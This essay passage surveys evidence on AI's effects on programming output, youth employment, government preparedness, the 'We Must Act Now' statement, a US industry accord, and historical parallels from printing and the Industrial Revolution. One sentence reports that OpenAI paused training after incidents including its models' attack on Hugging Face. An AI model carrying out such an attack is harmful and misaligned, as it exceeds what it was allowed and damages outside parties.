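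AI raised output by 44% in collections of code that the company had started since 2022. In older collections the estimate was only 12%, and it could be due to chance. This looks a lot like the factories of 1910, where owners added new motors to buildings that suited steam. But the newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

The company also had a new bottleneck in code review. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. AI took over much of the checking, with automated reviews rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. This is some of the best evidence that AI can help an organisation adapt to AI. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes afterwards, but this measure would miss flaws that take months to appear.

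None of this shows whether customers got more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also looked at the steps between writing code and releasing software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Using developers from a year earlier reduced the risk that the comparison group was already using AI privately.

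The study covers three kinds of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on a task until they finish it. The table shows the effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
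| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. Their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's work and people's, which is well below the level of one at which a bottleneck disappears. With two equally important kinds of work, X for AI and Z for people, that elasticity gives:

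Y = (0.5 X⁻³ + 0.5 Z⁻³)^(−1/3)

If Z stays at one, output can rise by at most 26%, however large X becomes. Their model has more than two stages, and people can move from writing code to reviewing it, so 26% is an illustration rather than a forecast. The limit would also rise if AI learned to do more of the remaining work, as it did with reviews at the company He and colleagues studied.

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether anyone used the extra software. Since the middle of 2025, developers have added many more apps to Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat more to Google Play, and hardly any more to SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users. Either many of the new apps are poor or people need more time to discover them. The data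 leave out software that companies write for themselves, which is a serious gap because AI may help most with small internal tools.

Developers also update new software packages more often than they used to, but much of the rise probably has nothing to do with AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) reports that packages that appeared after ChatGPT had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. The number had already reached 10 for packages from 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

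A 30% rise in finished products per worker would be a remarkable gain in any other industry, and it seems small only beside a seventeenfold rise in lines of code. Many of the figures that AI companies publish, including Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, measure early stages of production, so they can be much larger than the gain in finished products.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

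If AI were replacing people, recent graduates would probably notice early. They often do routine work that a senior colleague can check, and much of what they know comes from textbooks, which AI models have also learned from. In June 2026, 5.7% of recent American graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.1% of all workers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). A year earlier, the rate for recent graduates was 4.8%, according to Money. In a survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

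The most detailed evidence that they may be right comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The researchers used records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people in any month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, then divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising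 in jobs where AI mostly helps people do the tasks themselves.

The 19% figure compares young people in different jobs. It does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of their jobs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. They also caution that the gap shrinks when they account for occupations' education levels, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

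Remote work is the main rival explanation. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) points out that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Software developers, for example, rank high on both measures, while electricians rank low. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach remotely, so firms with remote staff have a reason to hire experienced people instead.

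Lambert and Schindler tested the two explanations with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a similar fall in the junior share of new hires. By 2025, the fall was about five percentage points larger in occupations that scored much higher on either measure. When they put both measures into the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI became much smaller and often could not be distinguished from zero.

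The timing also favours remote work over AI as the explanation for the decline in junior hiring. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the relative decline began in early 2022 in all four countries, months before ChatGPT existed. OPB's version of the story KERA published mentions a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that also found AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Employ America dates these graduates' troubles to before the pandemic, when their unemployment rate was already higher than that of other workers.

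But a decline that began without AI could still have continued because of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap they measured remained after they controlled for remote work, and that it kept widening until mid-2026. They also argue that remote work would not obviously explain why the losses are concentrated in jobs where AI replaces tasks. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, before the strongest agents were widely used, and cover hiring rather than total employment. Remote work probably explains much of the early decline, but the case that AI is adding to it has since become stronger.

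A more recent study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), used the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. If AI had suddenly closed the entry-level job market, unemployment among recent graduates should have jumped in June, July and August 2026. It was 7.3% for graduates aged 22 to 25, higher than the summer before but within the usual range, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate had not increased significantly either.

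Fairlie and Wu's result is consistent with the payroll data. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a hospital or a shop, which lowers employment in exposed jobs without raising unemployment. The household survey also includes too few young people in exposed occupations to detect a modest effect among them. A sudden collapse would be much easier to detect, so the survey is fairly good evidence that none happened that summer.

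Evidence from other places is just as mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. Effects appeared sooner in freelance work, where clients can decide whom to hire for each job. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

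### What an abrupt break would look like

The 1920s provide a rough standard for an abrupt rise in productivity growth. It rose by more than four percentage points within about a decade, in nearly every branch of manufacturing. A comparable rise today would have to reach hospitals, shops and builders as well as software companies. That has probably not happened yet, since software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and total use of new apps has not yet risen.

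An abrupt break in employment would probably involve mass dismissals, because a firm that only stops hiring shrinks no faster than its workers leave. So far, firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay has changed little. Total employment at the firms in ADP's sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. The gap for young workers widened steadily from 15% to 19% in the eleven months after July 2025.

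The clearest abrupt change has been in how programmers work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost zero to about 90%, with the fastest rise after a new model appeared in November 2025. Monthly spending on the main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Very few technologies have changed a skilled occupation's daily work that quickly, but what customers receive has changed much less.

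If the abrupt change in how programmers work spreads to employment, experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI are probably the group to watch, because their numbers have held up so far. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the main payroll figures every month, so a wave of dismissals among these workers should show up within months.

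## Whether governments and societies are prepared

A government might learn from monthly payroll figures that AI was displacing experienced workers. To be prepared, it also has to decide what to do before the harm becomes hard to undo, and have the money, trained staff and legal powers to carry out the decision.

### What preparation requires

Even noticing the change is hard. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of a job's "exposure" to AI. Two of them count what people do with Claude or with Microsoft's Copilot. The others use experts' judgements of what AI could do, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and the AI skills that employers mention in job advertisements. The measures differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, who are among the people a government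 would probably want to help first.

A large change can also go unnoticed if it happens in small steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as the moment when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. This would prevent arguments about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. But governments would have to get the figures from AI companies, whose published numbers are mostly self-reported.

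Officials who notice in time may still decide too late. In 2020, the American drug regulator held its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times the speed, so that it would last 31 hours and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

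Governments also lack some of the tools and staff they need to act. In early 2025, American and British civil servants who worked on sensitive matters could not easily use the strongest AI models, although the general public could. Formal hiring procedures often reject skilled applicants who lack the required qualifications, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think agencies should pay AI experts more. A government that can't recruit these experts will struggle to test AI systems and will have to rely on what the developers tell it. These problems are fairly cheap to fix, and fixing them would be worthwhile even if AI progress were slow.

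### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse only partly accept the argument that most preparation for extremely capable AI is pointless. According to that argument, nothing else will matter if the AI turns against people, and if it does what people intend, it can solve the remaining problems far better than anyone can today. They accept this reasoning for some work, such as searching by hand for drugs that AI may soon find much faster, but not for decisions people face before such AI exists, or for those where the chance to decide well disappears early. Machine-learning researchers, for example, can influence AI companies today by choosing where to work, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

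Rivals may also accept bargains now that they would refuse later. Suppose neither the United States nor China knows which of them will develop superintelligence first. Each should prefer a guaranteed fifth of the resulting wealth to a one-in-five chance of all of it, because a fifth would already be an enormous fortune. Once one country has developed superintelligence, it has no reason to share. The reasoning is sound, but the winner would have to keep its promise to share when nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it would be very hard to make such a promise credible.

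"Grand challenges" are developments that force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. One example is deciding who may claim resources in space. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually dwarf industry on Earth. A country that got there first might turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance. Russia did something similar on land, expanding its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours.

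MacAskill and Moorhouse expected new agreements on space by around 2027, though the date is uncertain because they relied mostly on private correspondence with international civil servants. The last major space treaty has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged, so a rule that countries adopt soon might still apply when it matters. The rule could be written to take effect only once an agreed condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. It would have very little downside if the condition were never met.

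Another grand challenge is how to treat AI systems that might have experiences of their own. Nobody knows how to test for this. Companies have commercial reasons to make AI companions seem to have feelings and to train AI workers to deny having any, so the systems' own statements are poor evidence. If the law ignores digital minds that can suffer, their owners could mistreat vast numbers of them. But if the law gives every copy of an AI system a vote, whichever system copies itself fastest will gain the most political power.

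For now, MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly recommend research into which rights would be desirable. That seems right, because rights are hard to take back, and a hasty law could entrench a mistake for a long time. A temporary ban on claiming asteroids carries much less risk, since governments can lift it later.

### The "We Must Act Now" statement

Many economists want governments to prepare for AI's effects on jobs and incomes. On 13 July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published *We Must Act Now*. Its organisers were the economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR.

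The statement has only four sentences and makes three points:

- AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years.
- This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Many people could lose their jobs, but living standards could also rise a great deal.
- Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these effects and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people and benefiting society.

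The signatories come from an unusually wide range of positions. They include Krugman, who is on the political left, and Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson, whom Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* places on the right. The Decoder also lists Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. People from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too. Within days there were nearly 2,000 signatories, which Axios attributes to the text being short and vague.

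Cowen's signature is a little surprising, since he expects AI to add only about half a percentage point a year to growth. But like Acemoglu, he can sign a statement about what AI could do without predicting that it will. And someone who believes that nobody can foresee AI's effects has good reason to prepare for several possibilities.

Acemoglu says he could not have signed the version of the statement that the organisers first brought him, and that he helped revise it before signing. He agrees most with its closing call to steer AI, because he thinks the industry's focus on AGI amounts to a plan to displace people from meaningful work. Smith guesses in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* that Acemoglu contributed the words about steering, but Acemoglu did not say which part he changed.

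Korinek gave the strongest argument for urgency, saying that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". His point about waiting is sound even if the transformation takes twenty years, because governments need years to negotiate treaties and set up agencies. His forecast of a few years is much more doubtful, given how slowly most firms have changed their work so far. Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* notes that Korinek joined Anthropic's economic research team in March. He may know more than most economists about what is coming, but his employer benefits when people believe its technology will soon transform the economy.

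### Whether anyone can steer AI

Smith refused to sign partly because the organisers named no policies. He argues that if they propose some later, people will associate every signatory with those policies. The economist David Henderson had a similar worry. In *This is something*, he agrees that AI may become very powerful and transform the economy, but he thinks the word "steer" sounds a lot like government control. He was disappointed that Cowen had signed.

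Smith also argues that steering is close to impossible, because inventors don't know how businesses will use their inventions. In 1765, James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power, so he could not have known whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. AI experts have also misjudged how AI would affect jobs. Hinton predicted that it would replace radiologists within a few years, but radiologists' hiring and salaries boomed instead. On Noahpinion, Smith concludes that a panel set up to favour worker-friendly AI would reward and punish innovators almost at random. He complains that Acemoglu has never explained who would do the steering.

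John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution doubts that governments would guide AI well even if they knew what outcome to aim for. In *AI Must We Act Now*, a Cato Institute podcast interview, he argues that they usually slow a technology to protect somebody. Companies that have spent billions on AI models may welcome rules that make it harder for new competitors to enter. Cochrane also fears censorship. He expects that if companies needed approval to release a chatbot, the regulator would start by asking it politically sensitive questions.

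Yet Cochrane accepted one counterexample from his interviewer, the government's advance orders for mRNA vaccines. A government can promise to buy a result without designing the invention itself. For example, it could offer to pay for AI tools that help nurses or teachers do more, and let developers work out how to build them.

Acemoglu's proposals go beyond a panel that picks technologies. *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists support for AI tools that make workers more effective, a review of how governments tax wages and capital gains, limits on the dominance of big technology companies, a stronger voice for workers, and a better safety net. Smith's objection is strong against officials who choose between lines of research, but it hardly applies to a safety net, which helps people however they lost their jobs. Lawmakers can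 also change taxes that favour machines over workers without predicting which machines firms will buy.

Bengio, who signed, wants people to make "collective, democratic choices" rather than leave the outcome to market forces, according to the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026). If governments stay out, companies and their investors will decide which AI abilities to develop. A supporter of Smith's view could reply that companies at least lose money when they guess wrong, while a panel of experts would be spending other people's money.

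The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks the statement is too bland to deserve this much argument. In *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, he calls it a request for research funding and says it helps the industry keep people talking about an AI future. He is right that few economists could disagree with the text. But he is criticizing the statement's usefulness, and governments could still be badly prepared.

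### Acting before or after the harm appears

Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, also declined to sign but rewrote the statement. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee (2026) agrees that AI will probably transform the economy but doubts that it will do so by 2030. He objects that the signatories mention lost jobs before higher living standards, even though most economists think technological progress does more good than harm.

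He mainly objects to building new guardrails before anyone knows what they should prevent. He argues that the harm may be small, existing institutions may cope with it, or the new rules may make things worse. Under his approach, the benefits come first, and leaders build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to problems.

Readers of his post replied that institutions may be too slow to respond in this way. One pointed out that Congress has done nothing about the harm social media does to children, although people have known about it for well over a decade. Another accepted that early rules might "freeze the wrong future", but thought it even riskier to assume that institutions could catch up with something that moves faster than they can legislate.

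McAfee and the signatories disagree less than their language suggests. A government that wants to respond quickly to mass lay-offs needs good data, available money and working payment systems before the lay-offs begin. It can put all three in place without deciding which kinds of AI to allow.

Waiting works well when a harm appears early, affects few people at first and can be repaired. Cochrane gives the example of aviation, where the first aeroplanes were dangerous and people fixed the problems as they found them. Job losses may be similar, because they would probably build up over months or years, and a government can replace at least some of the lost income. But if a small group used AI to seize complete control of a country, there might be nobody left with the power to respond.

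Smith thinks doing nothing may be the best economic policy, but he says AI is a very severe security threat that governments must act on. The case for early action is therefore stronger for security than for employment, although the signatories wrote mostly about the economy.

### Laws, accords and pauses

In March 2026, The Elders, a group that included Nobel prize winners and former presidents and prime ministers, declared that the gap in AI governance was "becoming a crisis". Their *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) called on governments to use the powers they already have. By December, several governments had acted, but their binding measures were slow compared with the voluntary ones.

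The European Union's AI Act shows how long a binding law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 or later. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI can handle doubled roughly every seven months in the years up to early 2025. The table shows how much longer those tasks would become by each of these dates if that rate held throughout.

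| Stage of the AI Act | Months after the proposal | Length of task AI can do, compared with April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force, August 2024 | about 39 | about 50 times |
| Original date for high-risk duties, August 2026 | about 63 | about 500 times |
| Earliest new date, December 2027 | about 79 | about 2,500 times |

The figures for 2026 and 2027 are extrapolations, and longer tasks don't mean proportionally greater danger. Lawmakers can also adapt a bill while they work on it. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Commission proposed the Act, and lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models before passing it. The postponement is a worse sign, because the EU had already agreed on the rules but did not apply them on time.

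The United States moved much faster by avoiding legislation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

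On 3 December, US officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

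Four months from signature to minimum standards is quick. At METR's seven-month doubling rate, the tasks AI can do would become only about 50% longer in that time. But the companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies also stressed the need to develop standards for the audits, so at first an auditor may have little to check a company against.

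Trump has called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). A company that missed a deadline would therefore break a promise but no law. The accord will be harder to uphold if an auditor finds a serious fault just before a profitable release.

In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. iDNES.cz reports that the force will coordinate federal work to keep America ahead in AI, which is a different aim from preventing harm. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have also discussed AI and agreed that safety measures are necessary. Cowen saw no prospect of international cooperation in 2023, so the talks are slight evidence against his judgement. However, they are still far from producing rules that each country could verify the other was following.

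The December meeting also dealt with recent discoveries by AI companies that affect the security of encryption. Officials and companies said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The White House added that the government has encouraged better cybersecurity for decades, including a move to systems ready for quantum computers. That move is useful emergency planning because the new systems may also protect against some of what AI discovers, though only where organisations have installed them.

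AI companies can pause quickly when they choose to. OpenAI paused some training of its most capable models in August and again in September 2026, after incidents that included its models' attack on Hugging Face. No legislature could have acted as fast. But OpenAI paused only after something had gone wrong. A company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume, and competition gives it a strong reason to resume soon.

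Help for people who lose their jobs is mostly still being planned. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, has ordered his officials to review early-warning signs of disruption and consider responses such as subsidised jobs and worker-owned companies. Cochrane calls these old policies in search of a new justification, and argues that making workers harder to dismiss would discourage firms from hiring them. Acemoglu, who wants a stronger safety net, told Fortune in August that he did not expect American policy to change radically for two years.

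Ryan Bourne, who interviewed Cochrane, warns that Congress may put off dealing with the national debt because it hopes AI will bring enough growth to cover it. If AI mainly helps people live longer, spending on the elderly could rise instead.

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent test of whether the United States can support a very large number of people at short notice. In March 2020, two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency, he signed a relief law worth about $2 trillion that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Congress chose a flat amount partly because many states' old computer systems could not match payments to each worker's former wage. Politicians approved the money faster than the states could have delivered a better-designed benefit. They might act more slowly if AI eliminated jobs gradually, because they would have no urgent deadline.

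### Panic, adjustment and trust

Cowen's claim that hardly anyone is prepared is mainly about psychology. On Marginal Revolution, he wrote that most people cannot truly imagine living in moving history. He called nearly all the reactions to AI he had seen, from optimists and pessimists alike, "copes", or ways to feel better about something people can't handle. He expected the greatest upheaval among the "chattering classes", who comment on public affairs for a living.

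But people can adjust to a change they hadn't imagined. Before 2020, hardly anyone had pictured schools and offices closing across much of the world, yet within weeks hundreds of millions of people had changed how they worked, shopped and saw their friends. Some emptied supermarket shelves, but mass panic was rare, as sociologists have generally found in other disasters. Distress was much more common. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that anxiety and depression rose by about a quarter worldwide in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. This fits Cowen's prediction of widespread disorientation better than his prediction of panic.

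Adjusting to AI could be harder than adjusting to the pandemic in one respect, because the disruption may not end. Most people expected the pandemic to pass, and many kept their jobs or received help until it did. A translator whose skills have lost their value has no similar end to wait for, and benefits would replace the income but not the work. Acemoglu doubts that liberal democracy could survive if more than half the population became jobless and felt dispensable. The changes Smith lists since 1990 were easier to absorb because most people kept working.

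Loss of trust may be a more serious problem than panic. People often judge technical advice by who gives it. Cochrane jokes, with some exaggeration, that Republicans and Democrats swapped their views on vaccines the minute the presidency changed hands. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could make this tendency worse, although they expect its overall effect on people's reasoning to be positive. Once people know a machine can argue well for any position, they might ignore its advice even when it is good, just as they can choose to doubt photographs because fakes exist.

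More encouragingly, in one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But the experiment only measured the effect on people who talked to an AI system, and those who trust AI least may never talk to one.

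## What earlier technologies did to the people who lived through them

Hardly anyone was prepared for the printing press or the steam engine, and few people today would give up either. Cowen relies on that record when he predicts that AI will do more good than harm. But many people who lived through the early decades of these technologies gained little, and some suffered badly.

### Printing and the growth of cities

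Dittmar (2011) notes in *Information Technology and Economic Change* that economists have found no trace of printing's economic benefits in national figures for productivity or income. One of them, Gregory Clark, called its effect "unmeasurably small", partly because books were such a minor part of the economy.

Dittmar looked at cities instead. Johannes Gutenberg developed his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two thirds. Dittmar compared these cities with others, allowing for differences such as size, harbours and universities. The cities with presses had grown no faster than the rest before 1500, but they grew about 20 percentage points more over the next century.

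Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow quickly, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to test for this. The recipe for metal type was a trade secret for decades, and most early printers had learned it from Gutenberg's circle, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press. Distance from Mainz was not clearly linked to growth before printing but was afterwards, which suggests that the press was the cause. This method gives a gain of 78 points, but the margin of error runs from almost no gain to a tripling of a city's population relative to similar cities.

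Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, doubts the method. Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another, so distance from almost any point can appear to explain how a technology spread, even if it spread from several centres or from none. Dittmar had tested distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg in place of Mainz, and found no significant effect on growth for any of them. These results are reassuring, but they don't show that distance from Mainz decided which cities got a press. The estimate of 20 points is safer because it doesn't depend on that distance.

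Nearly all of the gain went to port cities. Printers sold arithmetic textbooks that taught future merchants to calculate interest, profit shares and exchange rates, and manuals on double-entry bookkeeping. Merchants in port cities could use these skills in long-distance trade. In cities without a port, the estimated gain was small and could be due to chance.

City growth is also a poor measure of how well people lived. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so the cities grew only because migrants kept arriving. The migrants presumably expected a better life, which counts in printing's favour, but many of them were moving somewhere less healthy.

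### Printing and the wars of religion

Cowen suspects that the printing press contributed to Europe's religious wars. That would be true only if the press helped the Reformation succeed and the Reformation helped cause the wars.

The evidence that printing helped spread the Reformation is fairly good. Martin Luther's thirty publications between 1517 and 1520 sold more than 300,000 copies. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. The effect fell to 29 points by 1600, probably because politics mattered more later. The version published in 2014 gives that figure as a minimum.

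Rubin also uses distance from Mainz, because literate, independent cities may have welcomed both printers and Protestants for other reasons. Zhao's criticism therefore applies to Rubin's estimates too. Historians of the book have long disagreed about the link between printing and the Reformation. In 1958, Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin called it "ridiculous" to treat the Reformation as a product of the press. Most people could not read, and many heard the new ideas from a preacher or from someone reading a pamphlet aloud. Pettegree and Hall, in *The Reformation and the Book*, accept that print was crucial in Germany but question whether it was elsewhere.

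Still, scribes probably could not have spread Luther's writings as fast as printers did. According to Zhao, printers as far away as Basel had published them within two months of his protest at Wittenberg, and presses had produced about ten million copies of Reformation pamphlets by 1530.

The Reformation's role in causing the wars is less certain. The followers of Jan Hus fought a long religious war in Bohemia in the 1420s and 1430s, before Gutenberg had printed anything. The Thirty Years War began in 1618, a century after Luther's protest, and Catholic France later joined Protestant Sweden against the Catholic Habsburgs. Religious war didn't require printing, and rulers had other reasons to fight. But the press made religious dissent much harder to suppress, so it probably made the wars larger and longer.

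Printing helped to spread conflicts that did enormous damage. Historians commonly put deaths in the Thirty Years War at between 4.5 and 8 million. If printing was responsible for even a tenth of them, that would be several hundred thousand deaths. Dittmar reports that parts of north-eastern Germany lost up to 30% of their people. German cities with early presses grew more slowly than other German cities between 1500 and 1800. In Germany, where European printing began, the economic benefits of printing may have taken more than three centuries to outweigh the damage from those conflicts.

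### Whether the press itself changed society

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein thought her colleagues had overlooked the revolution that printing caused. Scribes added mistakes whenever they copied a text, but a printer could produce hundreds of nearly identical copies and correct errors in the next edition. Scholars in distant cities could consult the same tables and maps and build on each other's work. Eisenstein thought this did much to bring about the Reformation and modern science.

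Adrian Johns, a historian of science, rejected nearly all of this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). As Peter Stallybrass summarises his case, printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts, they often sold in small numbers, and their effects depended on who read them and how. Pirated editions were common, and readers had good reason to distrust what they bought. Print became trustworthy only because printers, booksellers and authors spent generations developing rules and reputations.

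Eisenstein and Johns each use the astronomer Tycho Brahe to support their side. Eisenstein argues that Tycho could see that older astronomical tables contradicted each other because he had printed copies of them side by side. Johns stresses that Tycho ran his own press and paper mill because he couldn't rely on ordinary printers.

The two historians debated the question in the *American Historical Review*. Eisenstein defended her position in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* (2002), and Johns answered her in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution* (2002). Many specialists think Johns won the wider argument, but Stallybrass thinks Eisenstein's main claim, that printing had revolutionary effects, is even stronger than she realised.

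Johns better explains why the results differed so much from place to place. Chinese printers had movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, but it led to nothing like the Reformation. Eisenstein is more convincing on speed, since scribes could not have produced ten million pamphlets under any set of customs. The press made much faster change possible, and institutions then strongly influenced what kind of change followed. This weakens Cowen's comparison, because some of the good he credits to the press came from customs and laws that a new technology doesn't bring with it.

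### Engels' pause

Historians know much more about living standards during the Industrial Revolution. In 1845 Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's co-author, described English workers who stayed poor while factory owners grew rich. The economic historian Robert Allen found that the best available statistics largely support this account, and he named the period "Engels' pause". According to Allen (2009), output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (what a worker's pay could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

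| Period | Growth of output per worker, a year | Growth of real wages, a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

From 1780 to 1840, the buying power of a worker's pay grew at an average rate that would add about 8% over forty years of work. From 1840 to 1900, it grew at an average rate that would add about 70% over forty years. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth.

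Allen explains both periods with one model. New machines made investment far more profitable, but there was not yet enough capital to equip every worker with them. Owners of capital therefore earned more while wages stood still. They saved much of this income and invested it in more factories, railways and housing. By about the middle of the century, the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity.

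Population growth also contributed to the pause. When Allen runs the model without it, the pause almost disappears, because there are fewer new workers to equip from each year's savings. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so it can explain the pause only in combination with the shortage of capital.

Allen argues that wages could not have kept up with productivity, because income had to shift to the owners before they could save enough. That conclusion is doubtful because it depends on his assumption that savings come only from profits and rents. A government could also have taxed some of the profits to build houses and sewers.

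### The dispute over wages

Other economic historians read the evidence differently. Clark thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than the standard figures indicate, which would make workers the main winners. Much of the disagreement is about the price index, since working out what wages could buy requires knowing what workers paid for bread, rent and clothes. Allen replies that the pause in wage growth is shorter and milder with Clark's prices but is still there.

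In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts agrees that what workers could buy grew more slowly than output per worker, but he finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers made became cheaper compared with the goods they bought. Suppose a mill produces twice as much cloth per worker, but the price of cloth halves. The owner can pay no more than before, and a weaver who spends most of his wage on food is hardly better off. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a good example of machines taking a large share of income from workers.

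If Crafts is right, employers' greed is a poor explanation for the pause. But in both his account and Allen's, workers benefited far less than the rise in output suggests.

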